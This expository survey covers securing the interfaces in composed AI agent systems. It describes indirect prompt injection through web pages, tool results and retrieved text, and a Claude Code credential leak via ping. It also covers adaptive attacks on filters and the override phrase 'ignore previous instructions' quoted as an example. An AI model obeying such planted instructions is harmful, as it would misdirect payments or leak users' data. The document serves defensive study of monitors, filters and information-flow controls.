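# Auditing the interfaces between components in composed AI systems

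## What passes between the parts of a composed AI system

A composed AI system joins several models, data stores and programs that pass information to one another. An assistant that looks up documents, calls other software and hands part of its work to a second model is a composed system, while a chatbot that answers from a single model is not. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical pipeline in which one stage prepares the user's query, another retrieves facts from a database, a language model drafts a response, and further stages check the draft before the user gets it. Many newer systems, usually called agents, also send messages, change files and spend money.

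An interface, or channel, is the point where one component passes information to another, together with the form that information takes. Interfaces seem like natural places to inspect a composed system, partly because much of the rest is inaccessible. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a workshop of thirty experts, that different parties often supply the base model, the software that coordinates it, the retrieval system and the helper agents. A human supervisor may see only the final output, even when the event that mattered happened earlier, in a tool call or a retrieval step.

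Researchers agree less about what to do at an interface. A monitor could read each message and stop the suspicious ones, or the system could restrict what a message can do, whatever it contains. Some researchers doubt that boundaries are the right place to look at all, and would rather judge whole runs or strengthen the components. Much of this depends on what crosses the boundaries.

### One expense claim

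Suppose a company runs an expense assistant. An employee photographs a €240 receipt from a print shop and types a note asking for reimbursement. The note goes directly to the orchestrator, the language model that plans the task and calls the other components. The photograph goes first to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content), and then to a projector, a small network that converts those embeddings into inputs the orchestrator accepts.

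The orchestrator next searches the company's policy documents and gets back a rule requiring a supplier check for claims over €200. It therefore writes a brief for a subagent, a second model with its own context and tools, which fetches the print shop's website and reports back. Finally, the orchestrator either calls a payment tool or emails the employee's manager.

| Step | What crosses | Form | Who can influence it |
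|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to orchestrator | The note | Free text | The employee |
| Photograph to orchestrator | Embeddings of the receipt | Array of numbers | Whoever printed or altered the receipt |
| Orchestrator to policy search | A query | Free text | The orchestrator, and all it has read |
| Policy search to orchestrator | Matching passages | Free text | Anyone who can edit the collection |
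| Orchestrator to subagent | A brief | Free text | The orchestrator, and all it has read |
| Subagent to web tool | An address to fetch | Typed field | The subagent, and all it has read |
| Website to subagent | The page | Free text | Whoever controls the page |
| Subagent to orchestrator | A report | Free text | The subagent, and all it has read |
| Orchestrator to payment or email tool | Payee, amount and memo, or address and message | Typed fields, some holding free text | The orchestrator, and all it has read |

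The last column matters most because it shows that, by the final step, the component that can spend money has taken in material from the print shop, the owner of a web page and everyone who can edit the policy collection.

### Typed fields, free text and arrays of numbers

A structured call works like a form: the payment tool accepts a payee, an amount and a memo, each with a declared type, and ordinary software can reject a call whose amount is not a number. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard through which agents discover and call external tools. Each tool publishes a schema, a machine-readable description of its inputs, and may publish another for its outputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and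 February 2026.

A type restricts the form of a value but doesn't ensure that the value is correct. An account number in the payee field has the right form whether it belongs to the employee or to a thief, and a memo field that accepts any string can contain any sentence.

Most of the traffic in the example is free text, which is attractive to monitor because both people and other models can read it. But the same request can be worded in an unlimited number of ways, so no program can list the dangerous wordings in advance.

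The projector's output is an array of numbers that the receiving model can use but a person can't read as text. The same is true of a KV cache, the internal state (keys and values) that a language model stores for the tokens it has processed. Some systems pass this cache between agents instead of text.

Real connections mix these forms, so the classification applies more to the parts of a message than to the connection that carries it. An MCP tool result can include text, images or audio alongside structured data, and a tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as text for compatibility with older software. Messages in Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, consist of parts that may be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

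### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one from those before it. When the orchestrator decides on the payment, a single sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the employee's note, the policy passages, the subagent's report and the model's own earlier reasoning. The receipt's embeddings also occupy positions in that sequence.

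Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tags are supposed to encode privilege, so that the operator's instructions outrank the user's and the model treats tool output as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are only more input, so whether the model respects them depends on what it learned in training.

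Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries solved this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the same fix can't be applied to language models, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token.

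In the resulting attack, called indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that the system will read while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on Bing's chatbot, among other systems. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but this attacker doesn't need access to the system, only to something it is likely to retrieve. In the expense example, the print shop's page might contain a line telling any AI reader to report the supplier as verified. If the subagent complies, the orchestrator receives the claim as the subagent's own finding, in a report that may not include the planted line.

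To find the cause, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. They then took a conversation that included the model's own reasoning and labelled all of it as user text. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, style overrode the label, and the probe still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment supports a causal reading. When the researchers rewrote forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

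These findings leave more room for hope than David C does. If the fault lies in how models represent the source of a text, better training might repair it, at least in part, though it is unclear whether training could ever provide a guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers in computer security and machine learning, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

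Even perfect labels would not be enough, because agents often have good reason to follow instructions they find while working. The rule about claims over €200 was retrieved text, and the assistant is useful only if it follows that rule. The system also needs a way to determine which retrieved text may instruct it, and on what matters.

### The confused deputy

That question of standing is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it write, and the billing information was lost.

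Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not keep them apart. Checking the file name would not have helped much, since the compiler would have needed a new rule for every new sensitive file. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

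*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the general definition of a confused deputy. A privilege (*o*, *r*) is a right *r* over an object *o*. A confused deputy occurs when a user *U* lacks a privilege (*o*, *r*) that a deputy *D* has, and *D* exercises it because *U* sent *D* a request.

Agents can meet these conditions without any injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is who they claim to be and the request is plain, but only the agent has access to the personnel database. If it answers, it uses its own permission to give the employee data they can't access themselves.

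With indirect injection, the less privileged party is the author of a web page. The definition fits a little awkwardly, since that author never sends the deputy anything through a channel for requests. The page becomes a request only because the model treats it as one, whereas Hardy's compiler could distinguish the file name from its other inputs. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage a confused one can do.

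### Reference monitors and chokepoints

The standard way to limit such damage comes from military computing. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, considered machines shared by people with different security clearances and assumed that some of the legitimate users were malicious. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what is permitted. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for analysts to test completely.

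Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but suspended the check while most of the operating system's own code ran, even when that code was working on a user's behalf. So the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. A language model that screens messages for another model may be a useful filter, but nobody can test it completely either, so on Anderson's terms it is not a reference monitor.

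*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned this thinking into design principles, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object. Least privilege gives each program and user only the permissions its job requires; for instance, a subagent that reads websites does not need the payment tool. Saltzer and Schroeder added that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is hard to achieve when a model takes in many sources as one stream.

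A graph of the system can show where a monitor would have to be placed. Its nodes are components, outside sources and actions, and its arrows are channels. A set of channels is a cut if every path from the untrusted sources *S* to the consequential actions *T* uses at least one of them. A chokepoint is a cut small enough to guard, whether one channel or a few. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly allows a reference monitor to be spread over several enforcement points, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them.

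In the expense assistant, let *S* contain the receipt, the policy collection and the website, and let *T* contain payments and emails. The two channels from the orchestrator to the payment and email tools form a cut. No single channel does, because the receipt can influence a payment and the website can influence an email along paths that share no channel.

This result depends on the drawing being complete. The subagent's web requests also leave the company, and the address it fetches could carry confidential data out. Once *T* includes those requests, the two guarded channels are no longer a cut. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar case with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran the network-testing command `ping` without asking. Instructions hidden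 in a code file led the agent to leak credentials through the name lookup that `ping` performs.

Surapani and colleagues stress that the graph of information also differs from the graph of authority. The information graph records where content came from and where it can flow, while the authority graph records who delegated what to whom. An email inbox belongs to both, since an agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. To make a sound decision on a payment, a system has to consult both graphs together. Information-flow control is one way to keep the information graph available for that decision. It labels data by trust and secrecy and enforces rules on where data with each label may go.

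A "narrow" interface can mean one with few channels (a small cut) or one with few bits per channel, and people often switch between these meanings when arguing about interfaces. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages the format allows. An approve-or-reject field carries one bit. An amount below €10,000, in whole cents, has a million possible values, or about 20 bits. A report of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, allows up to 24,000 bits, and 500 embeddings of 4,000 sixteen-bit numbers allow up to 32 million.

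When a system has only a few channels, auditors can feasibly check them all. When the channels carry only a few bits, an attacker has little room to hide instructions, and the legitimate messages are easier to specify. A system can have either property without the other. The single channel to the email tool carries whole letters, while fifty yes-or-no channels carry only fifty bits in total. Even a one-bit message can do harm, since a thief who controls that bit can steal money if it authorizes a payment.

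### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, depends heavily on the attack, so a system's score against one attack may not predict its behaviour under another. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, and counted a success only when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. A fake user command succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. The same command with forged reasoning attached succeeded 56 to 70% of the time.

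Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack under way. They have to report it with the attack success rate, because an expense assistant that makes no payments would prevent every fraudulent payment but also fail to make the legitimate ones.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags, and it can be much higher per claim than per message. The expense claim in the table above crosses nine interfaces. If a monitor checks each one, wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and makes its errors independently, it will interrupt about 8.6% of honest claims (1 − 0.99⁹). When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor catches nearly every attack. If ten of 10,000 messages are malicious, a monitor with the same 1% rate that catches nine of them will also raise about 100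 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, unlike a static test set, which is fixed beforehand. A filter that blocks known phrases can score perfectly on a static set containing those phrases and fail when an attacker rewords them. A static score therefore gives at best a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

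## The case for reading every message at the boundary

A direct way to protect the expense assistant is to put a reader at each interface, meaning a program or a second model that inspects every message before the next component receives it. For example, a reader between the website and the subagent could compare the page with the brief, which was a request for information about the print shop. It might detect that one line of the page is addressed to AI systems instead of customers.

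The system already produces almost everything such a reader needs. An orchestrator has to write down each tool call and each subagent brief, so the messages already exist as separate objects, and many systems log them. The reader also works without access to the weights of the models on either side, so companies that rent their models and can't inspect or retrain them can still use one, and it can stay in place when a supplier replaces a model.

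Reading every message at the boundary can require only a small addition to a system. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a reader that sits between an agent and its tools and returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review before each action runs. It applies 170 rules, usually within a few milliseconds, and any agent that uses MCP can adopt it. A language model can judge the ambiguous cases, and if that model is unreachable, the verdict is review, so the failure doesn't let the action through by default. The rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios, though Yang compiled both the rules and the scenarios. They gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 further scenarios, but Yang had patched the rules by then and doesn't present this as a test on unseen cases.

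### Failures that appear only between components

A reader can also catch accidents that no check on a single component would detect. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), an ICML workshop study, describes a pipeline in which a retriever found documents and a generator wrote answers from them. A rebuild of the search index changed how the system normalised, or scaled, its embeddings before comparing them. This shifted the similarity scores between queries and documents, and the retriever began to flood the generator with irrelevant material. The generator then produced confident wrong answers. The pipeline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for 11 days because every component kept passing its health checks.

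The fault was that the passages were irrelevant to the question, so a monitor had to see both to find it. Checking types would not have helped, since an irrelevant passage has the same form as a relevant one. A reader that checked whether the passages were relevant to the question could have raised an alarm on the first day. A nightly run of test questions through the whole pipeline could have done the same, so the case is clearer evidence for looking beyond single components than for looking at interfaces in particular.

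Paul and Nandy go further and conclude that composed systems fail at the boundaries between components rather than within them. They sorted 150 incidents, from open-source projects and anonymised companies, into 23 failure modes and measured how well several safeguards worked. By their figures, typed interfaces reduced boundary failures by 92%, and semantic validators, which check the meaning of what crosses a boundary, caught 81% of silent degradation between components. Systems with three or more safeguards cut their average recovery time by 71%, while no single safeguard cut it by more than 40%.

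It is hard to know how reliable these numbers are. In their slides, Paul and Nandy don't explain how they chose the incidents, whether independent coders agreed on the categories, or how many faults they injected into their six-component test system. The 92% and 81% figures don't appear in the abstract of *Compound AI System Reliability*. One of the five categories, "generation failures", sounds like something that happens inside a component, and neither the slides nor the abstract gives the number of incidents in each category. The pipeline is a good example of a failure that component checks miss, but the study doesn't establish how common such failures are.

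Accidents are also easier to guard against than attacks, because attackers look for the failures a validator misses. If a validator really does catch 81% of accidental failures, it removes most of the problem, since accidents such as an index rebuild aren't designed to get past it.

### Two filters around a tool call

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case for reading messages as a defence against attackers. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, they placed two filters between an agent and its tools, each an ordinary language model with a fixed prompt.

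When the agent proposes a tool call, the Minimizer receives the user's original task, a description of the tool and the proposed arguments, and returns only the arguments the tool needs. After the tool runs, the Sanitizer receives the result and the user's task. It rewrites the result in the same format, without any injected instruction unrelated to the task, and records whether the original was safe and what it removed. The agent never receives the original result. In the expense example, the Minimizer would strip the employee's bank details from a search for the print shop, and the Sanitizer would return the shop's page without the planted line.

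The main test ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which some of the data the agent reads contains planted instructions.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Injection detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
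| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Both filters | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |
| CaMeL (published figures) | 53.60% | 54.50% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack and raised utility under attack by 19 points, because the agent still received the useful part of each result. The Minimizer prevented many data thefts but also removed details the agent needed, so adding it to the Sanitizer lowered utility without improving security on this test.

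CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and controls where data may flow, also reached 0%, but with lower utility. This comparison is rougher than the table suggests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's figures, so they took them from its own publication. Their appendix also gives the Sanitizer's utility without attack as 67.68%, while the table gives 74.09%. Using the lower figure, the Sanitizer's utility is still 14 points above CaMeL's, but it is 15 points below the utility with no defence, rather than the 9 in the table.

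The paper reports that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and never mistook a harmless result for an attack. The second claim fits poorly with another of the paper's findings. It examines nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the Sanitizer even without an attack, and attributes seven to the agent's own mistakes. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed information the task required.

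The results were similar on τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations to which they added data theft. Attack success fell from 56.09% to 0%, and utility without attack rose from 51.73% to 59.09%. An injection detector also stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 6.90% of its tasks.

### What the benchmarks measured

A score of 0% may reflect a strong filter or weak attacks, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that weak attacks are much of the reason. Existing benchmarks mostly use rigid injections, often with special tags or formatting that a language model can recognise easily.

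The scoring had faults too. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaced content that the agent needed, such as the amount and account number for a bill it had to pay, so no defence could have completed the task. In another task, the agent had to send someone a summary, and it passed only if the recipient's inbox contained exactly one new message. An agent that sent the correct summary and one extra message failed. Repairing such faults raised the utility of an undefended GPT-4o agent under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%.

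Agent Security Bench, another popular test, had a more serious problem. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose freely from the full set, which still contained the attacker's tools, attack success without any defence fell from about 70% to 9.25%, so most of GPT-4o's apparent vulnerability had come from the benchmark. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell only from 62.58% to 52.92%. The benchmark also gave a full utility score to an agent that simply called every available tool.

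The benchmarks could still expose a weak defence. Spotlighting, which marks off tool results with special characters, left attack success on AgentDojo at 41.65%. Several other defences kept it close to zero, but attacks this rigid can't show which of them would stop a determined attacker. Comparing the better filters therefore requires harder tests.

### Flagging and cutting

Some filters only decide whether a message is safe. *Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier from Meta, is typical. *RAISED* (2026) describes one common setup in which the classifier scores each tool response, and the system replaces the whole response with a notice that it has omitted the data if the score is below 0.5. The subagent would lose the print shop's address along with the planted line.

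*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how defences against injected instructions affect an agent's ability to complete its tasks. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 55.52% of its tasks under attack, and 37.80% of attacks succeeded. With the Prompt Guard 2 classifier, it completed 20.80%, and 27.15% of attacks still succeeded. Two stricter classifiers, ProtectAI and PIGuard, held attack success below 2%, but even without attacks the agent completed none of its tasks with ProtectAI and 10% with PIGuard.

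These classifiers detect instructions well enough, but they can't distinguish the ones the agent should follow. A filter that removed the company's rule about claims over €200 would break the expense assistant. A reader given the user's task is more likely to make the distinction correctly, because it can check whether an instruction serves that task.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses that context. It prompts an off-the-shelf language model to check whether a tool result contains an injected instruction and, if so, to extract it. Because the model may not copy the text exactly, ordinary software then looks for the same words in the same order, allowing for differences in between, and deletes the match. The rest of the result goes to the agent unchanged.

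On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and filter, PromptArmor reduced the attack success rate from 54.53% to 0% and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results. The same model had been easy to hijack as an agent, so a model can apparently detect an injection when prompted to look for one and still follow it while doing another task. Shi and colleagues argue that such a filter improves whenever general-purpose models do, without retraining. Their results support this, since with the older GPT-3.5 as the filter, 6.84% of attacks succeeded and 11.24% of clean results were wrongly flagged.

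Rewriting doesn't always require a language model. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) scores how each sentence agrees or conflicts with the trusted instructions and removes suspect sentences. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules. It also makes a good argument for cleaning messages even when another mechanism already blocks harmful actions, because a model that has read an injection keeps following it and neglects the user's task. However, one of its rules matches the wrapper that AgentDojo puts around its injections, so a good score on AgentDojo would be weak evidence that the rule is useful elsewhere.

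### A harder test for rewriting filters

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared PromptArmor with their own Sanitizer using three stages of attack, moving to each new stage only where the earlier ones had failed. The first stage used AgentDojo's existing attacks. The second used seven templates that disguised the injected instruction as trustworthy metadata, sometimes beside an obvious decoy. In the third, a language model that knew about the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from earlier attempts.

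| Additional attacks that succeeded | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attacks | 8.0% | 0% |
| Deceptive templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive attacker | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

They attribute the gap to how the filters work. PromptArmor has to find the injected text before it can delete it, whereas the Sanitizer rewrites the whole result and explains what it left out, so it depends less on the injection being recognizable.

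The 30% figure is an estimate for one demanding setting. The test covered only the Slack tasks, where GPT-4o was especially exposed: with no defence, one standard attack succeeded 60.63% of the time on those tasks, compared with 11.61% on office tasks. The test also came from the Sanitizer's own developers. But it shows that the 0% on AgentDojo depended on more than the filter.

The result for PromptArmor is harder to reconcile with what its developers found. Shi and colleagues ran their own adaptive test, in which a program used feedback to evolve attack templates, and reported that 0.34% of attacks succeeded. That search may have been weak. Against an agent with no defence, the templates evolved against PromptArmor succeeded only 36.99% of the time, while templates evolved without it succeeded 70.48% of the time. Evolving templates against PromptArmor seems to have made them much less effective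 without helping them get past it. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) offers some outside evidence, from question answering instead of agents. Across six models and 17 kinds of injection, models that read text filtered by PromptArmor still followed the planted instructions 66.3% of the time on average, the worst result of the three filters tested.

### Converting messages to a fixed form

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, think detection cannot keep up with attackers, who can always find a new wording. They propose passing no free text to the assistant.

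Each kind of task has its own small language, 𝓛 = (𝒦, 𝒱, 𝒯). 𝒦 is a finite set of permitted fields, 𝒱 gives the values each field may take, and 𝒯 sets the types for values that can't be listed in advance, such as prices and dates. A language model derives these definitions from records of harmless conversations. The languages for travel, insurance and property have between 112 and 217 fields each.

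Suppose a travel company's agent writes that a room costs about 145 euros a night and that the offer is about to expire. A language model first converts the message into fields, including a price per night of 145. Ordinary software then checks every field and discards anything the language doesn't permit. The urgency disappears because no field can hold it. Names are still a risk because an attacker could call a hotel "ignore previous instructions". The software therefore replaces each name with a label such as "hotel_3" and restores the name when the assistant replies.

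The Sanitizer also exposes a language model to hostile text, and if the attacker fools that model, nothing else checks its output. Here, even a fooled converter can pass on only what the checking program accepts. That program is also small and predictable, which brings it closer to Anderson's reference monitor.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on 864 attacks in which an outside agent tried to manipulate a user's assistant or extract private data. With GPT-5, the success rate of attacks that aimed to manipulate the assistant's behaviour fell from 60% to 3%. On the travel tasks, the converter alone reduced this rate from 55.32% to 1.09%, and the assistant's plans improved slightly.

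The design includes a second filter for private data, which replaces a home address with "the Paris area", for example. It edits the user's data before the assistant receives it, whereas the Minimizer edits arguments that the agent has already written, possibly under an attacker's influence. The second filter never receives the outsider's messages, so an attacker can't use them to manipulate it.

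A converter works only where someone can say in advance what a legitimate message contains. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't serve a web-search assistant, because that assistant's purpose is to read text. In the expense assistant, the supplier check could return a few fields, but the policy search couldn't easily do so, because its passages are rules in prose. A converter also doesn't check whether a message is true, so a false statement that the print shop is a registered business would still fit its field.

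### Newer models and vaguer requests

Researchers tested filters on newer models in 2026, but they mostly tested flagging filters and seldom used the strongest models available. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with no defence. The attack's success rate will therefore be close to zero with any filter in front of that model, whatever the filter's quality. The loss of utility is easier to see, since PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced utility without attack by a quarter to a half on every model tested. When the attack adapted to the defence, its success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash.

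A better guard can avoid much of the loss of utility. *CT0* (2026), which describes a family of models for cybersecurity, compares several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. One guard reduced the successful attacks to four, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With a better guard, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The sample is small and the set of attacks was fixed, but the result fits the claim that guards improve as models do.

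A better reader may not help when the user lets the text decide what the agent does. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they specified. Some named the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one given in the request. Others named no action, such as asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on the fully specified requests and 54.2% of the time on the open ones. The pattern also held for ProtectAI and DataFilter, a filter that rewrites messages. An item that an attacker adds to a to-do list looks like any other item, and the user asked the agent to follow them all. To reject it, the reader would have to know who wrote it, which the message may not reveal.

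## The case for restricting what a message can do

A message may not reveal who wrote it, but the software that fetched it usually records where it came from. Some researchers would therefore track the source of each piece of information, instead of trying to recognise bad messages, and arrange the system so that nothing from an untrusted source can authorise an action. No instruction on the print shop's page could then cause the expense assistant to pay a stranger.

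This approach is modelled on the parameterised query, the defence against SQL injection. Web developers first tried to recognise and remove dangerous input, but attackers kept finding cases they had missed. Parameterised queries succeeded because they made recognition unnecessary. Willison (2025), who gave prompt injection its name, likewise argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector with a 99% success rate is useless in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

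The parallel is only partial. Unlike SQL, natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so ordinary software outside the model has to separate them by controlling which text reaches which model and what each model's output can do. A parameterised query also protects only the structure of the command, but an agent that makes payments needs protection for the values too. If a thief's account number arrives in the payee field, the database will store it like any other value.

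### Keeping the planner away from the text

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between them and stores each result under a variable name.

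Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the print shop's website. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the page, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the page to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the job is done. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2. An instruction planted in the page can corrupt the summary but can't reach the model that calls the tools.

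Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Even so, Willison called the design "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, including text that someone has tricked the user into pasting.

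### A program written before the data arrives

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, found another weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the address and send the document, and the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model extract the attacker's address instead. The assistant still follows the plan, but sends the document to the attacker.

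Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking values as well as protecting the plan. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from the meeting notes carries the notes' tags with it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags. An email policy might ask the user to approve any message to an untrusted recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and the policies control how that value is used.

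Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss is modest, but other measurements are much less favourable. The 53.60% that Bhagwatkar and colleagues quoted comes from the same publication, so the result depends heavily on the configuration. *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a competing system, adapted CaMeL's released code to AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but when no attack was present, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

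*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports results on newly generated attacks for both CaMeL and PromptArmor, a filter that deletes suspected injections. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, with a utility of 27.5%. PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks to succeed but kept utility at 90%. Given those numbers, many developers would choose the filter unless a single successful attack could be ruinous.

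### Labels and the payment call

Information-flow control makes this tracking systematic. Each value has a label (*c*, *i*), where *c* is its secrecy and *i* its integrity, meaning how far the system trusts its source. With two levels of each, public is below secret and untrusted is below trusted. When a value depends on two others, the system combines their labels:

(*c*₁, *i*₁) ⊔ (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂))

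A value computed from two inputs is as secret as the more secret input and as untrusted as the less trusted one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) states this rule for any number of levels. Each field of a tool then has a maximum secrecy level and a minimum integrity level, and a value may enter the field only if its label is within both limits.

Suppose the expense assistant's plan looks for the payee's account number in the employee's note and the subagent's report. A line planted on the print shop's page gives a thief's account as the one to use for reimbursements. The payment tool is allowed to receive secret data, so only integrity matters here.

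| Field | Where the value came from | Combined label | Integrity required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Note (secret, trusted) and report (public, untrusted) | Secret, untrusted | Trusted | Blocked |
| Amount | Receipt (secret, untrusted) | Secret, untrusted | Trusted | Blocked |
| Memo | Note (secret, trusted) and receipt (secret, untrusted) | Secret, untrusted | None | Allowed |

The check blocks the payee because the website could have influenced it, whether or not the account number looks suspicious. It would block even the employee's own account number if that number had arrived by the same route. A better plan would take the account number from the logged-in user's payroll record, which is secret but trusted.

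The amount is harder to handle, because the check blocks €240 even though it is the correct figure. If the employee typed the amount into the note, the system would treat it as trusted. But these designs assume that the user is honest, so they don't protect against an employee who inflates a claim.

The secrecy half of the label guards against leaks through the subagent's web requests. An address that contains anything from the payroll record is secret, and a tool that contacts outside websites should accept only public values. Richer labels list who may read each value, and a value that combines two others may be read only by people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive an email that draws on both.

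### FIDES: letting the planner see more

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it reads any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system whose planner can read some results before choosing its next action. In FIDES, the planner's context has its own label. When a tool returns a result, FIDES leaves the trusted parts visible and moves any part that would lower the context's integrity into a variable. For example, the planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body.

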